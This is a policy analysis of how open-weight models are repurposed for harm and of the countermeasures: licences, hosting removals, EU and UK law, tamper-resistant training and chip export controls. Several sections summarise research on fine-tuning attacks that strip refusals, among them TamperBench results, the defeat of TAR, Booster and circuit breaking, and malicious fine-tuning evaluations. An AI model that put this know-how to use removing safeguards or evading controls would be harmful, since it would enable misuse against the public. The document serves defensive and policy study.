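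The safety information was often vague. Many cards warned that a model might produce harmful content but did not explain what the developer had tested or when the safeguards failed. The paper measured coverage by counting keywords, so even cards that appear to cover safety well may contain little useful information. A card that mentions cybersecurity might describe a serious test or include only a one-sentence warning. The amount of detail depended mostly on the developer, and popular models were no better documented than others.

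Chae and colleagues propose a modified Apache licence with a use policy attached, and a standard safety card that records which other models influenced the one being released. In response to the objection that nobody can enforce such terms, they suggest that hosting sites could make users acknowledge the safety information before downloading, let them report misuse, and remove models that people repeatedly misuse. They acknowledge that researchers still have to measure whether any of this reduces misuse. The proposal has some value because it would make honest companies' duties clearer, but it would not affect an army with its own copy of a model.

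### What hosting sites can do

Hugging Face lets a developer gate a model, so that users must log in, share their contact details and accept the terms before they can download it. The developer can also choose to approve each request by hand. This solves part of the contract problem, because the developer has a record that a particular account agreed. But a user can give a false name, and anyone who gets access can upload the files again. Other accounts soon offered copies of Llama 2 on Hugging Face without Meta's gate.

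Sites can also remove a model or block downloads. In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan, a version of GPT-J that he had fine-tuned on posts from a notoriously racist message board. Hugging Face first restricted access and then disabled downloads. By then users had downloaded the model more than a thousand times, and a copy remained available from the Internet Archive.

Developers have had similar trouble withdrawing their own models. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the most widely used image generators. Another account put the same files back on the site, under almost the same name, so that programs relying on them would keep working. Many people who relied on the files had legitimate projects, but restoring the files for them also kept the model available to everyone else.

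The largest removal involved derivatives. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. Many of the banned models were small adapters that people used to make sexual images of celebrities. In July the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, where Civitai users had organised to save them. Many had new names that did not reveal whom they depicted.

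The payment companies quickly got Civitai to change its rules, which suggests that a site's suppliers can have more influence over it than a model's licensor does. The ban also made the models harder for newcomers to find, but an organised community moved thousands of files in about two months. It could also have used torrents or a private chat group, where no moderator would have seen the files. Sharing them this way is easy because an adapter can be a few dozen megabytes, smaller than many phone videos.

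Hosting sites rely heavily on reports from users because a file of weights doesn't show what the model is for. A moderator can read the description but has to run the model to test it, and if the model produces child abuse images, the test could be a crime. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a partial solution, a power for ministers to let chosen organisations possess such models for testing.

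### The European Union's threshold for modifiers

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it and publish a summary of its training data, among other duties. Someone who fine-tunes the model can also become a provider. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

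Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near a third. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so for a model with N parameters, originally trained on D tokens and fine-tuned on d tokens, the ratio is

6Nd / 6ND = d / D

The model's size cancels out, so a modifier passes the threshold only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. Llama 2 13B was trained on two trillion tokens, which puts the threshold at about 667 billion. ChatBIT's fine-tuning data, generously estimated at 100 million tokens, was about 1/6,700 of that. Three passes through the data would still leave the project more than 2,000 times too small. LoRA needs even less computing because it skips some of the calculations for the frozen weights.

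The threshold is also rising. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so someone modifying one of the larger ones would need to train it on around 12 trillion to reach the threshold. When the amount of computation used to train the original model is unknown, the guidelines use a third of a fixed amount instead, which for ordinary general-purpose models is still about 3.3 × 10²² operations. The ChatBIT fine-tuning would have taken about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations for each pass through the data.

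The one-third rule doesn't apply to object detectors such as YOLOv5, because they are not general-purpose models. If it did, small vision models would need much less computing to reach the threshold. YOLOv5's standard recipe uses only 118,000 photographs, so a drone company that retrained the model on 40,000 battlefield pictures, with the same number of passes, would use just over a third as much computing as the original training.

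The rule makes sense for the Commission's purpose, which was to avoid giving every small company that adapts a chatbot the same paperwork as a large developer. Even a modifier above the threshold has duties only for the part it changed. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification matters for misuse, since training on a few examples can remove a model's refusals.

Another part of the Act assigns duties by purpose. A company that adapts a general AI system for a listed high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, takes on the provider's duties for that system, however little computing it used. This is much closer to a rule on repurposing, although the high-risk list covers civilian life and government services.

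Neither rule applies to AI systems used, "with or without modification", exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the Act excludes them. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as defence ministries. If a contractor later sells the same system to a civilian police force, the Act can apply.

### Making the adapted model itself illegal

British law already made it a crime to create or possess AI-generated abuse images, but not to possess a model fine-tuned to produce them. According to the government's factsheet, offenders were selling these models to each other for significant profits. The Internet Watch Foundation found one web page that linked to models reproducing the likenesses of 128 named victims.

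Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. The next two sections do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which should cover a small adapter file as well as a whole model. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

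The offence avoids several problems with licences. The police bring the case, so it doesn't depend on whether the developer wants to sue or owns a copyright. They don't have to prove which public model the offender started from, or that the offender used the tool to make an image. The law also applies to British nationals and companies abroad. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent, the director is guilty too.

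Hosts have a defence if they did not know what a user had uploaded and removed it promptly once they found out. This gives them a strong reason to act on reports, but much less reason to search uploads unprompted.

The government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers. The offence depends on what somebody made or adapted the tool for, so a general image generator is not covered merely because an offender could misuse it. An adapter trained on abuse images is easy to classify, but a model trained on adult pornography that can also produce illegal images is harder, because prosecutors would have to show what its maker intended it for, perhaps from messages or advertisements.

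The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but the government is bringing it into force in stages. Section 72 was not yet in force in late August. A third set of commencement regulations had appeared by mid-October, so the section 72 offence may have taken effect since August.

A parallel offence for "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images of real people, moved faster. The law firm DWF's guide for police forces, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), lists the provisions on these tools among those that took effect on 29 June. In October the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on using the provisions.

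The European Union has instead put more responsibility on the companies that supply AI systems. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from an international network of reporting hotlines, describes a prohibition in the AI Act that took effect on 2 December 2026. It bans systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material. It also bans a system that foreseeably and repeatably generates such material without significant technical changes, if its provider has not taken adequate steps to prevent this. The prohibition also covers intentionally using an AI system to generate such material.

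The second ban could affect ordinary open image models, which the British offence does not cover. Users of the first Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by changing a line or two of code. If regulators don't count that as a significant change, a developer who relies on a removable filter might be breaking the law. Fines for prohibited practices under the Act can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

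Fines will not deter an anonymous forum member. In June 2026, EU lawmakers provisionally agreed on criminal rules that apply to individuals and also cover AI systems adapted to produce abuse material. Parliament and the member states must still formally adopt the rules, and each country must then write them into its own law.

### Which users each measure reaches

| Measure | Firms with assets | Visible online communities | Hidden criminals | Foreign armies |
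|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence with use limits | Often effective, if they clearly accepted it | Weak unless the hosting site enforces it | No effect | No effect |
| Removal by hosting sites | Small; they can keep their own copies | Disruptive until members find another site | Slows newcomers | No effect |
| EU duties on modifiers | Apply to very large modifications or high-risk uses | Almost never apply | No effect | Military systems excluded |
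| Offences for adapted tools | Strong deterrent | Strong where police can identify members | Useful after police find a suspect | No effect |

Criminal law has the most promise against harmful derivatives, but it is easiest to write for tools with no legitimate use, and hacking tools can have one. Britain's Computer Misuse Act already makes it a crime to make or supply a program intending that someone will use it to break into computers, which could cover a British seller of something like WormGPT. The Act would be much harder to use against the developer of ARTEX, who published a tool that security testers could use lawfully.

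A model that guides a weapon is even harder to regulate, because the state that ordered it considers it lawful. Legislators could make it a crime for private citizens to build one without permission, and weapons laws in many countries may already do so. But they have no such power over another country's army, and their own army would expect an exemption.

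## Making a model hard to adapt for harm before release

Licences and criminal laws can't reach many of the people who repurpose models, but a developer can try to change the model itself before publishing it. Researchers call a model tamper-resistant if it is hard to remove its safeguards or restore its missing abilities by further training. Tamper resistance would matter most against users whom no court can reach, since it doesn't depend on knowing who they are.

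### Why refusal training comes undone

Developers usually wait until late in a language model's training, after it has learned from a vast amount of text, to teach it to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tune it on examples of such requests paired with refusals. This makes refusals more likely, but whatever the model learned earlier about the subject stays in its weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities.

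An attacker who wants to remove the refusals therefore has to teach the model very little, which is why ten examples were enough to undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten examples can't teach a model much chemistry, but they can make it answer questions it used to refuse.

Open models are easy to adapt for harm. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 of them, with up to eight billion parameters each, against nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 settings of each. It scored their answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied and were specific and convincing. Every model scored above 0.74 under its most damaging attack, including five to which other researchers had added special defences. In a smaller trial, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters reached 0.88 and 0.93, so greater size doesn't seem to protect a model.

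Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge, because careless fine-tuning can ruin a model. Without that condition, one attacked version of Qwen3-8B looked very harmful, but its general knowledge score had dropped from 59 percent to 18 percent. A model this damaged will comply with almost any request but give a criminal little practical help.

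Even harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals. A law firm that retrains a model on its own contracts may unintentionally end up with one that answers requests the original would have refused.

### Leaving dangerous material out

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats.

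Their filter first searches for key terms, which the team used a language model to extract from 24,453 scientific documents on threat-related biology. It flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms, which came to about 8 percent of the documents. In the strong version, the team discarded all the flagged documents. In a weaker version, used only for the last 50 billion tokens, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones, which cut the share removed from about 9 percent to 5. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model.

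The team tested the models with questions about subjects that are close to biological weapons but not dangerous in themselves, such as which mutations appeared when a flu virus spread through the air. The standard version has four answers per question, and always picking the longest one scores 46 percent. The team therefore removed the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

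The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 documents for about 10,000 steps (updates of the weights) and 305 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted this training, which was more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful requests scramble its internal processing. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

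The 10,000-step attack took 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost perhaps $100 to rent, and used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training material. The researchers who compiled the threat-related documents and accompanying tests spent over $200,000 on what was a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons instructions. Compiling the real instructions would take rarer expertise.

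Filtering training data fails when the user supplies the missing information. Researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the abstract was included. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the text, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. This is less worrying for rare knowledge, because someone who already has the right paper can read it. The weakness is more serious when a user has thousands of documents and needs a machine to get through them.

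Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Other researchers filtered out rude and hateful text, and their models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. They also mixed false biology into the training text, expecting it to make the models more resistant, but it often raised the models' scores, possibly because any text that resembled biology made them better at guessing.

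These models were small and weaker than others of their size, and the test measured recall of facts. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from related ones, so the result may not hold for the models that governments worry about most.

### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills

Moonshot tried removing data from the training of a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Kimi blog describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has nearly three trillion parameters. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at breaking into software as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it that. The company traced the improvement to security-related text in a middle stage of training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed, in which a model is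 rewarded for succeeding at tasks. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

To measure the effect of training Kimi K3.1 Pro to reduce its hacking skills, Moonshot tested it on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code chosen by the attacker. The released model succeeded on 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without the reduction and 33.3 percent for the earlier K3, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

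The removal therefore doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5 percent to 19 percent, but it cancelled only about a sixth of the 57-point improvement over K3. For a hacker who can try several targets, a tool that succeeds four times in five is nearly as useful as one that succeeds nine times in ten.

This may have worked so much less well than filtering biology for several reasons. Moonshot started from K3, whose weights already contained whatever it had learned about security, whereas O'Brien's team trained from scratch. The test also supplies the source code in the prompt, and supplied text defeated the biology filter. Finally, finding a flaw in a program is close to fixing one, so a model that practises debugging will get better at both.

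The comparison doesn't show which of these mattered most. It also measures the model as released, not after someone has fine-tuned it to restore what Moonshot removed.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as wanting only to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot reports that DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, the open model that the South Korean attacker mainly used, scores 85.7 percent on the same test. K3.1 Pro therefore adds little to what hackers could already download. Still, few developers have published a comparison with and without the removed data, which is much more informative than a company's assurance that it filtered its training set.

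### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamper-resistant training starts from a finished model and tries to make it a bad starting point for an attacker. In symbols, the developer's aim is to

choose θ to minimise H(A(θ)), subject to U(θ) ≥ u

Here θ is the set of weights the developer will publish, and A(θ) is the set an attacker gets by training them further. H measures how well a model performs the harmful task, U measures how well it performs useful ones, and u is the lowest usefulness the developer will accept. The developer wants a model that is useful at release and still bad at the harmful task after the attacker's training.

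The attacker's training is ordinary fine-tuning. If L(θ) is the model's error on the attacker's examples, each step replaces θ with

θ − η∇L(θ)

The gradient, ∇L(θ), is the direction in which the error rises fastest, so subtracting it makes the error fall. The attacker chooses the step size, η, as well as the examples and the number of steps. The attacker also makes these choices after seeing the weights, and can start again from a fresh copy whenever an attempt fails. A real guarantee would have to hold for the worst attack that anyone could afford:

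choose θ to minimise the maximum of H(A(θ)) over all affordable A, subject to U(θ) ≥ u

Nobody can calculate that maximum for a large model, so researchers train the model against a few simulated attacks and hope the resistance extends to others.

In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR, the best-known early method. Its inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would. Its outer loop then adjusts the original weights to make the same attack less effective at producing the harmful ability and to preserve the model's other abilities. After many repetitions, the simulated attacks should make little progress.

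Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and another defence later that year. They found that the defences' apparent resistance depended heavily on which attack the designers had tested, and that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat them. O'Brien and colleagues did not use TAR, citing this work and another study, both of which found that TAR struggled against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

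Hossain and colleagues found that the published TAR version of Llama 3 scored about 18 percent on their general knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 45 percent for the ordinary version. A developer who set the minimum acceptable score, u, at 40 percent would have had to reject it. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. In return, TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, to about 0.76.

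They also applied seven defences to each of three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2 percent harmful examples, a defence called Booster cut the score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after the team had tuned it for that attack. Against a strong attack, no version of Booster got the score below 0.82, so testing only the weak attack would have made the problem look nearly solved. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues also found that designers across the field often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred.

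One reason for the gap is that TAR simulates a new attack for every update of the defence, which takes so much computation that designers tend to simulate short attacks. If the defence needs 1,000 updates and each simulated attack takes 100 steps, the developer has to compute 100,000 attack steps. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a method that needs less computation. It runs one long attack, records the total change in the weights, δ, and reuses that change for many updates. With 50 updates per attack, the same example needs 2,000 attack steps.

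During those updates, PATCHER reduces

α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

where L is now the model's error on a set of safe responses. The first term makes the model respond safely after the attack, the second makes it respond safely before, and α sets the balance between them. The paper also proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a bound on the error in the defender's training signal grows as the real attack becomes longer than the simulated one. This helps to explain why defences trained on short attacks fail against long ones.

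The main experiments used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows how many harmful requests from one benchmark the model answered after attackers fine-tuned all its weights on three sets of harmful examples.

| Attacker's training examples | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| Second set | 70.4% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| Third set | 76.1% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

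PATCHER is clearly better than the older methods on the first set, but on the third it barely improves on ordinary safety training. Its advantage there is somewhat larger on two other benchmarks. An attacker would use whichever examples worked best, so the last row matters most. PATCHER is progress, and reusing attacks may make much stronger defences practical, but the method has the weakness Qi and colleagues identified in 2024.

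The best results of 2025 and 2026 therefore favour filtering as a way to keep narrow factual knowledge out of a model. Training against simulated attackers can make refusals harder to remove, but so far only for attackers who make little effort.

### Attacking one's own model first

A developer who can't prevent fine-tuning can at least test how dangerous it could make a model. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained unpublished versions of the model to be as dangerous as its staff could make them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

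The researchers chose two fields, biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning while it could browse the web. Web access made this test more realistic, because a real attacker could also give the model material it had never learned. For cybersecurity, they had the model practise capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text.

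The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" level of danger in the company's safety policy. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well. The company's internal safety group agreed that the larger model had not reached the "High" level in either field, even with OpenAI's own training tools, and these findings contributed to the decision to release it.

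This is a much better basis for a decision than testing whether the model refuses, because it assumes that the refusals will disappear. OpenAI's engineers also had more skill and better tools than nearly any criminal. But the name "worst case" overstates what the test shows, since, as O'Brien and colleagues point out about their own attacks, such a test gives only a lower bound on what the worst attack could do. Fine-tuning methods improve, and somebody may attack the released weights in 2028 with techniques that nobody had in 2025.

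Another drawback of comparing a new model with those already available is that small increases in capability add up. If ten developers in turn each release a model that is 3 percent more capable than the best open one, the last model is 34 percent more capable than the one they started from (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34), even though no single release advanced the frontier by much. According to Maier, Moonshot justified releasing K3.1 Pro partly by pointing out that it was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The level of capability acceptable under this argument rises as closed models improve. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's "High" level, avoids the problem as long as the company doesn't move it.

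### Why military abilities are hard to remove

These methods work well against biological weapons because the dangerous knowledge is rare and most users never need it. A developer can remove papers on how to make a virus spread more easily from the training data and still sell the model to schools, banks and most laboratories. Some military knowledge, such as how to design nuclear weapons, is similar. But armies mostly want models for tasks that civilians also do every day.

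The object detector YOLOv5 is normally trained on photographs labelled with 80 kinds of everyday object, including cars, buses and trucks but not tanks. Leaving tanks out does not stop an engineer from adding them by fine-tuning, because the detector can already pick out features that tanks share with trucks. To prevent this, the developers would have to remove trucks as well, and the detector could no longer count traffic.

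Tamper-resistant training also struggles when a harmful use needs the same ability as a legitimate one. Many army trucks are commercial models painted green, so any model that detects delivery trucks well can also be fine-tuned to detect army trucks well. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia is an even harder case, because its software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks, which a fire service might also want to detect.

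Route planning is just as general. Suppose a delivery company can send a van over a bridge in 40 minutes or around the river in 55. There is a one in four chance that traffic on the bridge will add 80 minutes, so the expected time over the bridge is

40 + 0.25 × 80 = 60 minutes

and the van should go around. An army supply officer may have the same two roads and a one in four chance that shelling will close the bridge for 80 minutes. The calculation and the answer are identical. A model that can't do it for the officer can't do it for the delivery company either, and refusing to help whenever the word "shelling" appears would also turn away an aid convoy.

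A bus company manager might ask a model to summarise 40 maintenance reports, listing which vehicles are out of service and what parts they need. A brigade's maintenance officer could ask for the same summary of 40 reports on armoured carriers. The model needs no military knowledge to write it, because the reports are in the prompt. Filtering is weakest in this situation, as the open-book biology questions showed.

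Developers could still remove distinctly military material from the training data, such as field manuals, targeting procedures and labelled pictures of particular tanks. This would make an unmodified model less useful to a staff officer and might delay a poorly organised armed group, but it would do little against an army. O'Brien's team expects a would-be bioweapons maker to be held back mainly by a shortage of good training material, but armies produce their own in the course of fighting. Smaller groups can collect pictures from social media, as some Ukrainian drone companies do.

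## Computing power as a point of control

An army that ignores licences and trains on its own data still needs computers. A government can try to limit repurposing by restricting hardware, but how well this works depends on how many chips the job needs, and some ways of repurposing a model need only one.

### What it costs to adapt a model

At the usual six operations per parameter for each token, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes

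6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 100 × 10⁶ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

Nvidia rates its H100 data-centre chip at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Real jobs run at perhaps 40 percent of that speed, so one chip would need about 29 hours. Renting it at $3 an hour would cost less than $100. The table applies the same speed to other jobs.

| Job | Operations | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the small YOLOv5 detector on 40,000 pictures | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 25 minutes |
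| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 29 hours |
| Training Llama 2 13B from scratch | 1.6 × 10²³ | 13 years |
| Training Llama 3.1 405B from scratch | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3,000 years |
| Training a model at the abandoned American threshold | 10²⁶ | 7,900 years |

The first figure is optimistic, because small vision models don't fully use a large chip. But an engineer could also do that job on a gaming PC in a few days.

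The abandoned threshold was 2.4 million times the computation used in the fine-tuning job. A government could set a lower one. A threshold of 10¹⁹ operations would cover this job, but it would also cover anyone else who ran one chip for seven hours, including most university laboratories.

Memory is a bigger obstacle than speed. Updating every weight by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.1 terabytes for this model, so it requires at least 14 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Fourteen chips would finish in about two hours. LoRA doesn't update the original weights, so an engineer can compress them to four bits each. They then take up 35 gigabytes and fit on one chip.

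### What it costs to run one

Running the largest open models takes much more hardware. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 27 July 2026, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. At four bits per weight, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Servers usually hold eight such chips, so running the model takes three servers, even before allowing much memory for users' conversations. Retraining every weight in the usual way would take about 560 such chips.

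The computing power needed also depends on how many people use the model. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Suppose 100,000 staff officers each put 100,000 tokens a day through the 70-billion-parameter model, which is plausible if they feed it long documents. That comes to 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a day, 33 times as many as the fine-tuning took in total. The army would need at least 40 chips at the speed assumed above, and probably several hundred, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

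Hardware controls are therefore more likely to limit large-scale use of a model than to limit its adaptation. They have almost no chance of limiting the use of small detectors, which run on a single cheap board.

### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

Until 15 January 2026, BIS normally refused licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. On that date, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, an older chip with the H100's speed and more memory. The rule is still in force.

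The exporter has to certify that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use and that no such user will get remote access to them. It must also list any intended remote users that are based, or have a parent company based, in China, Russia or six other places. The buyer has to check its customers' identities. An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment, but only to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter stated. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by methods of its choosing, which it does not describe.

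One condition could affect open models directly. If the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers may transfer weights trained on them to any user not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese developer from openly releasing a model it had trained on rented H200s, because publishing weights makes them available to everyone, though BIS may not have intended this.

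If BIS does allow such releases, the ban on military users becomes much less effective. A civilian company could train a model on licensed H200 chips and publish it, and the Chinese army could then run it on other hardware.

So far China's government has limited the trade more than this rule has. Commerce approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee records cited in Crawford's *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026). The first H200s reached Chinese companies only in August. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) put the American allowance at up to 100,000 per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's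 *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

### Rented chips and identity checks

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, as Greenberg Traurig explains. But the company could rent the same chips from a foreign owner instead of importing them. Crawford cites a CBS report that the Malaysian firms Megaspeed and Aolani provided Alibaba and ByteDance with computing power on servers that included restricted Nvidia chips.

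In January 2026, Crowell & Moring (2026) noted that BIS still did not consider cloud services to be exports. That month the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote use of controlled chips. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). In its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Washington think tank IAPS considers the Senate's definition of cloud services too narrow.

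BIS then acted without the new law. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. It regulates the chips in a data centre instead of the rental contract. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that it will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The same rule removed control number 4E091, the unenforced control on closed models' weights.

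BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would take more than ten years to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. But they could in theory finish the 70-billion-parameter fine-tuning in under three minutes, or run more than 40 copies of Kimi K3 at 16 chips each. The limit makes sense for slowing China's leading developers, but it does almost nothing to stop anyone from adapting a model those developers have already released. A customer might also stay under the limit by renting from several data centres that aren't linked.

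To comply, a data centre has to find out where each large customer's ultimate parent company is based, which amounts to an identity check. In January 2024 Commerce proposed a broader rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report those training powerful models. It appears never to have finalised the rule. Cloud companies therefore mostly decide for themselves whether to check the identity of people who rent only a few chips, unless the chips came with licence conditions.

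Wider checks would still catch mainly customers who used their own names. An army contractor, for example, could rent chips through a front company. The cloud company also can't learn from a customer's name what the customer is training. A target-recognition model and a crop-disease model can use the same chip for the same number of hours, and the company can't tell them apart unless it looks at the data.

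Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* mentions cloud customer checks as an obstacle for American firms that might try to host banned models through subsidiaries. These checks don't apply to a firm or an army that runs the weights in its own data centre.

### Smuggled and Chinese-made chips

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is uncertain because researchers have to extrapolate from the dozen or so schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

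Enforcement good enough to hold back a frontier developer could still fail to prevent repurposing. If enforcement had stopped 99 percent of the smuggled chips, the remaining 4,500 would need nearly two years to train a model using 10²⁶ operations, and the model would be badly out of date by then. But the same chips could run almost 190 copies of Kimi K3, at three servers each, or complete more than 3,700 of the fine-tuning jobs a day.

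Russia has also benefited from smuggling. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that an Indian pharmaceutical company had supplied Russia with more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, within six months. The price of about $37,500 each suggests chips comparable to the H100. Together, such chips would be rated at about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. That is about 100 times the baseline national capacity in Russia's AI strategy, if both figures refer to the same kind of arithmetic. At full rated speed, the chips could train a model like Llama 3.1 405B in eight weeks. If they all work and are in one place, Russia's shortage of computing power may be less severe than its official figures suggest.

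China can increasingly use its own chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, then head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Reliable figures for 2026 are scarce, though James reports that Chinese-made chips now dominate the home market. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that H200 sales ease Chinese developers' chip shortage in the short term without slowing China's effort to replace American chips.

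These chips are more than adequate to run models. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so 11 of them can hold Kimi K3's weights. Even if Huawei made only 200,000 chips a year and the army received one percent of them, the army would have enough for well over 100 copies of the model. American controls can make computing power scarcer for Chinese companies, but the Chinese government decides who gets the chips that remain.

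### Checking where chips are

American officials have mostly relied on tips, trade records and visits to find smuggled chips. They have also hidden trackers in selected shipments of AI servers, according to a Reuters report cited in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025). The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check the location of advanced chips after export.

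The most promising way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore and could not answer a server there in less than 26 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but the chip's owner can't make it seem closer.

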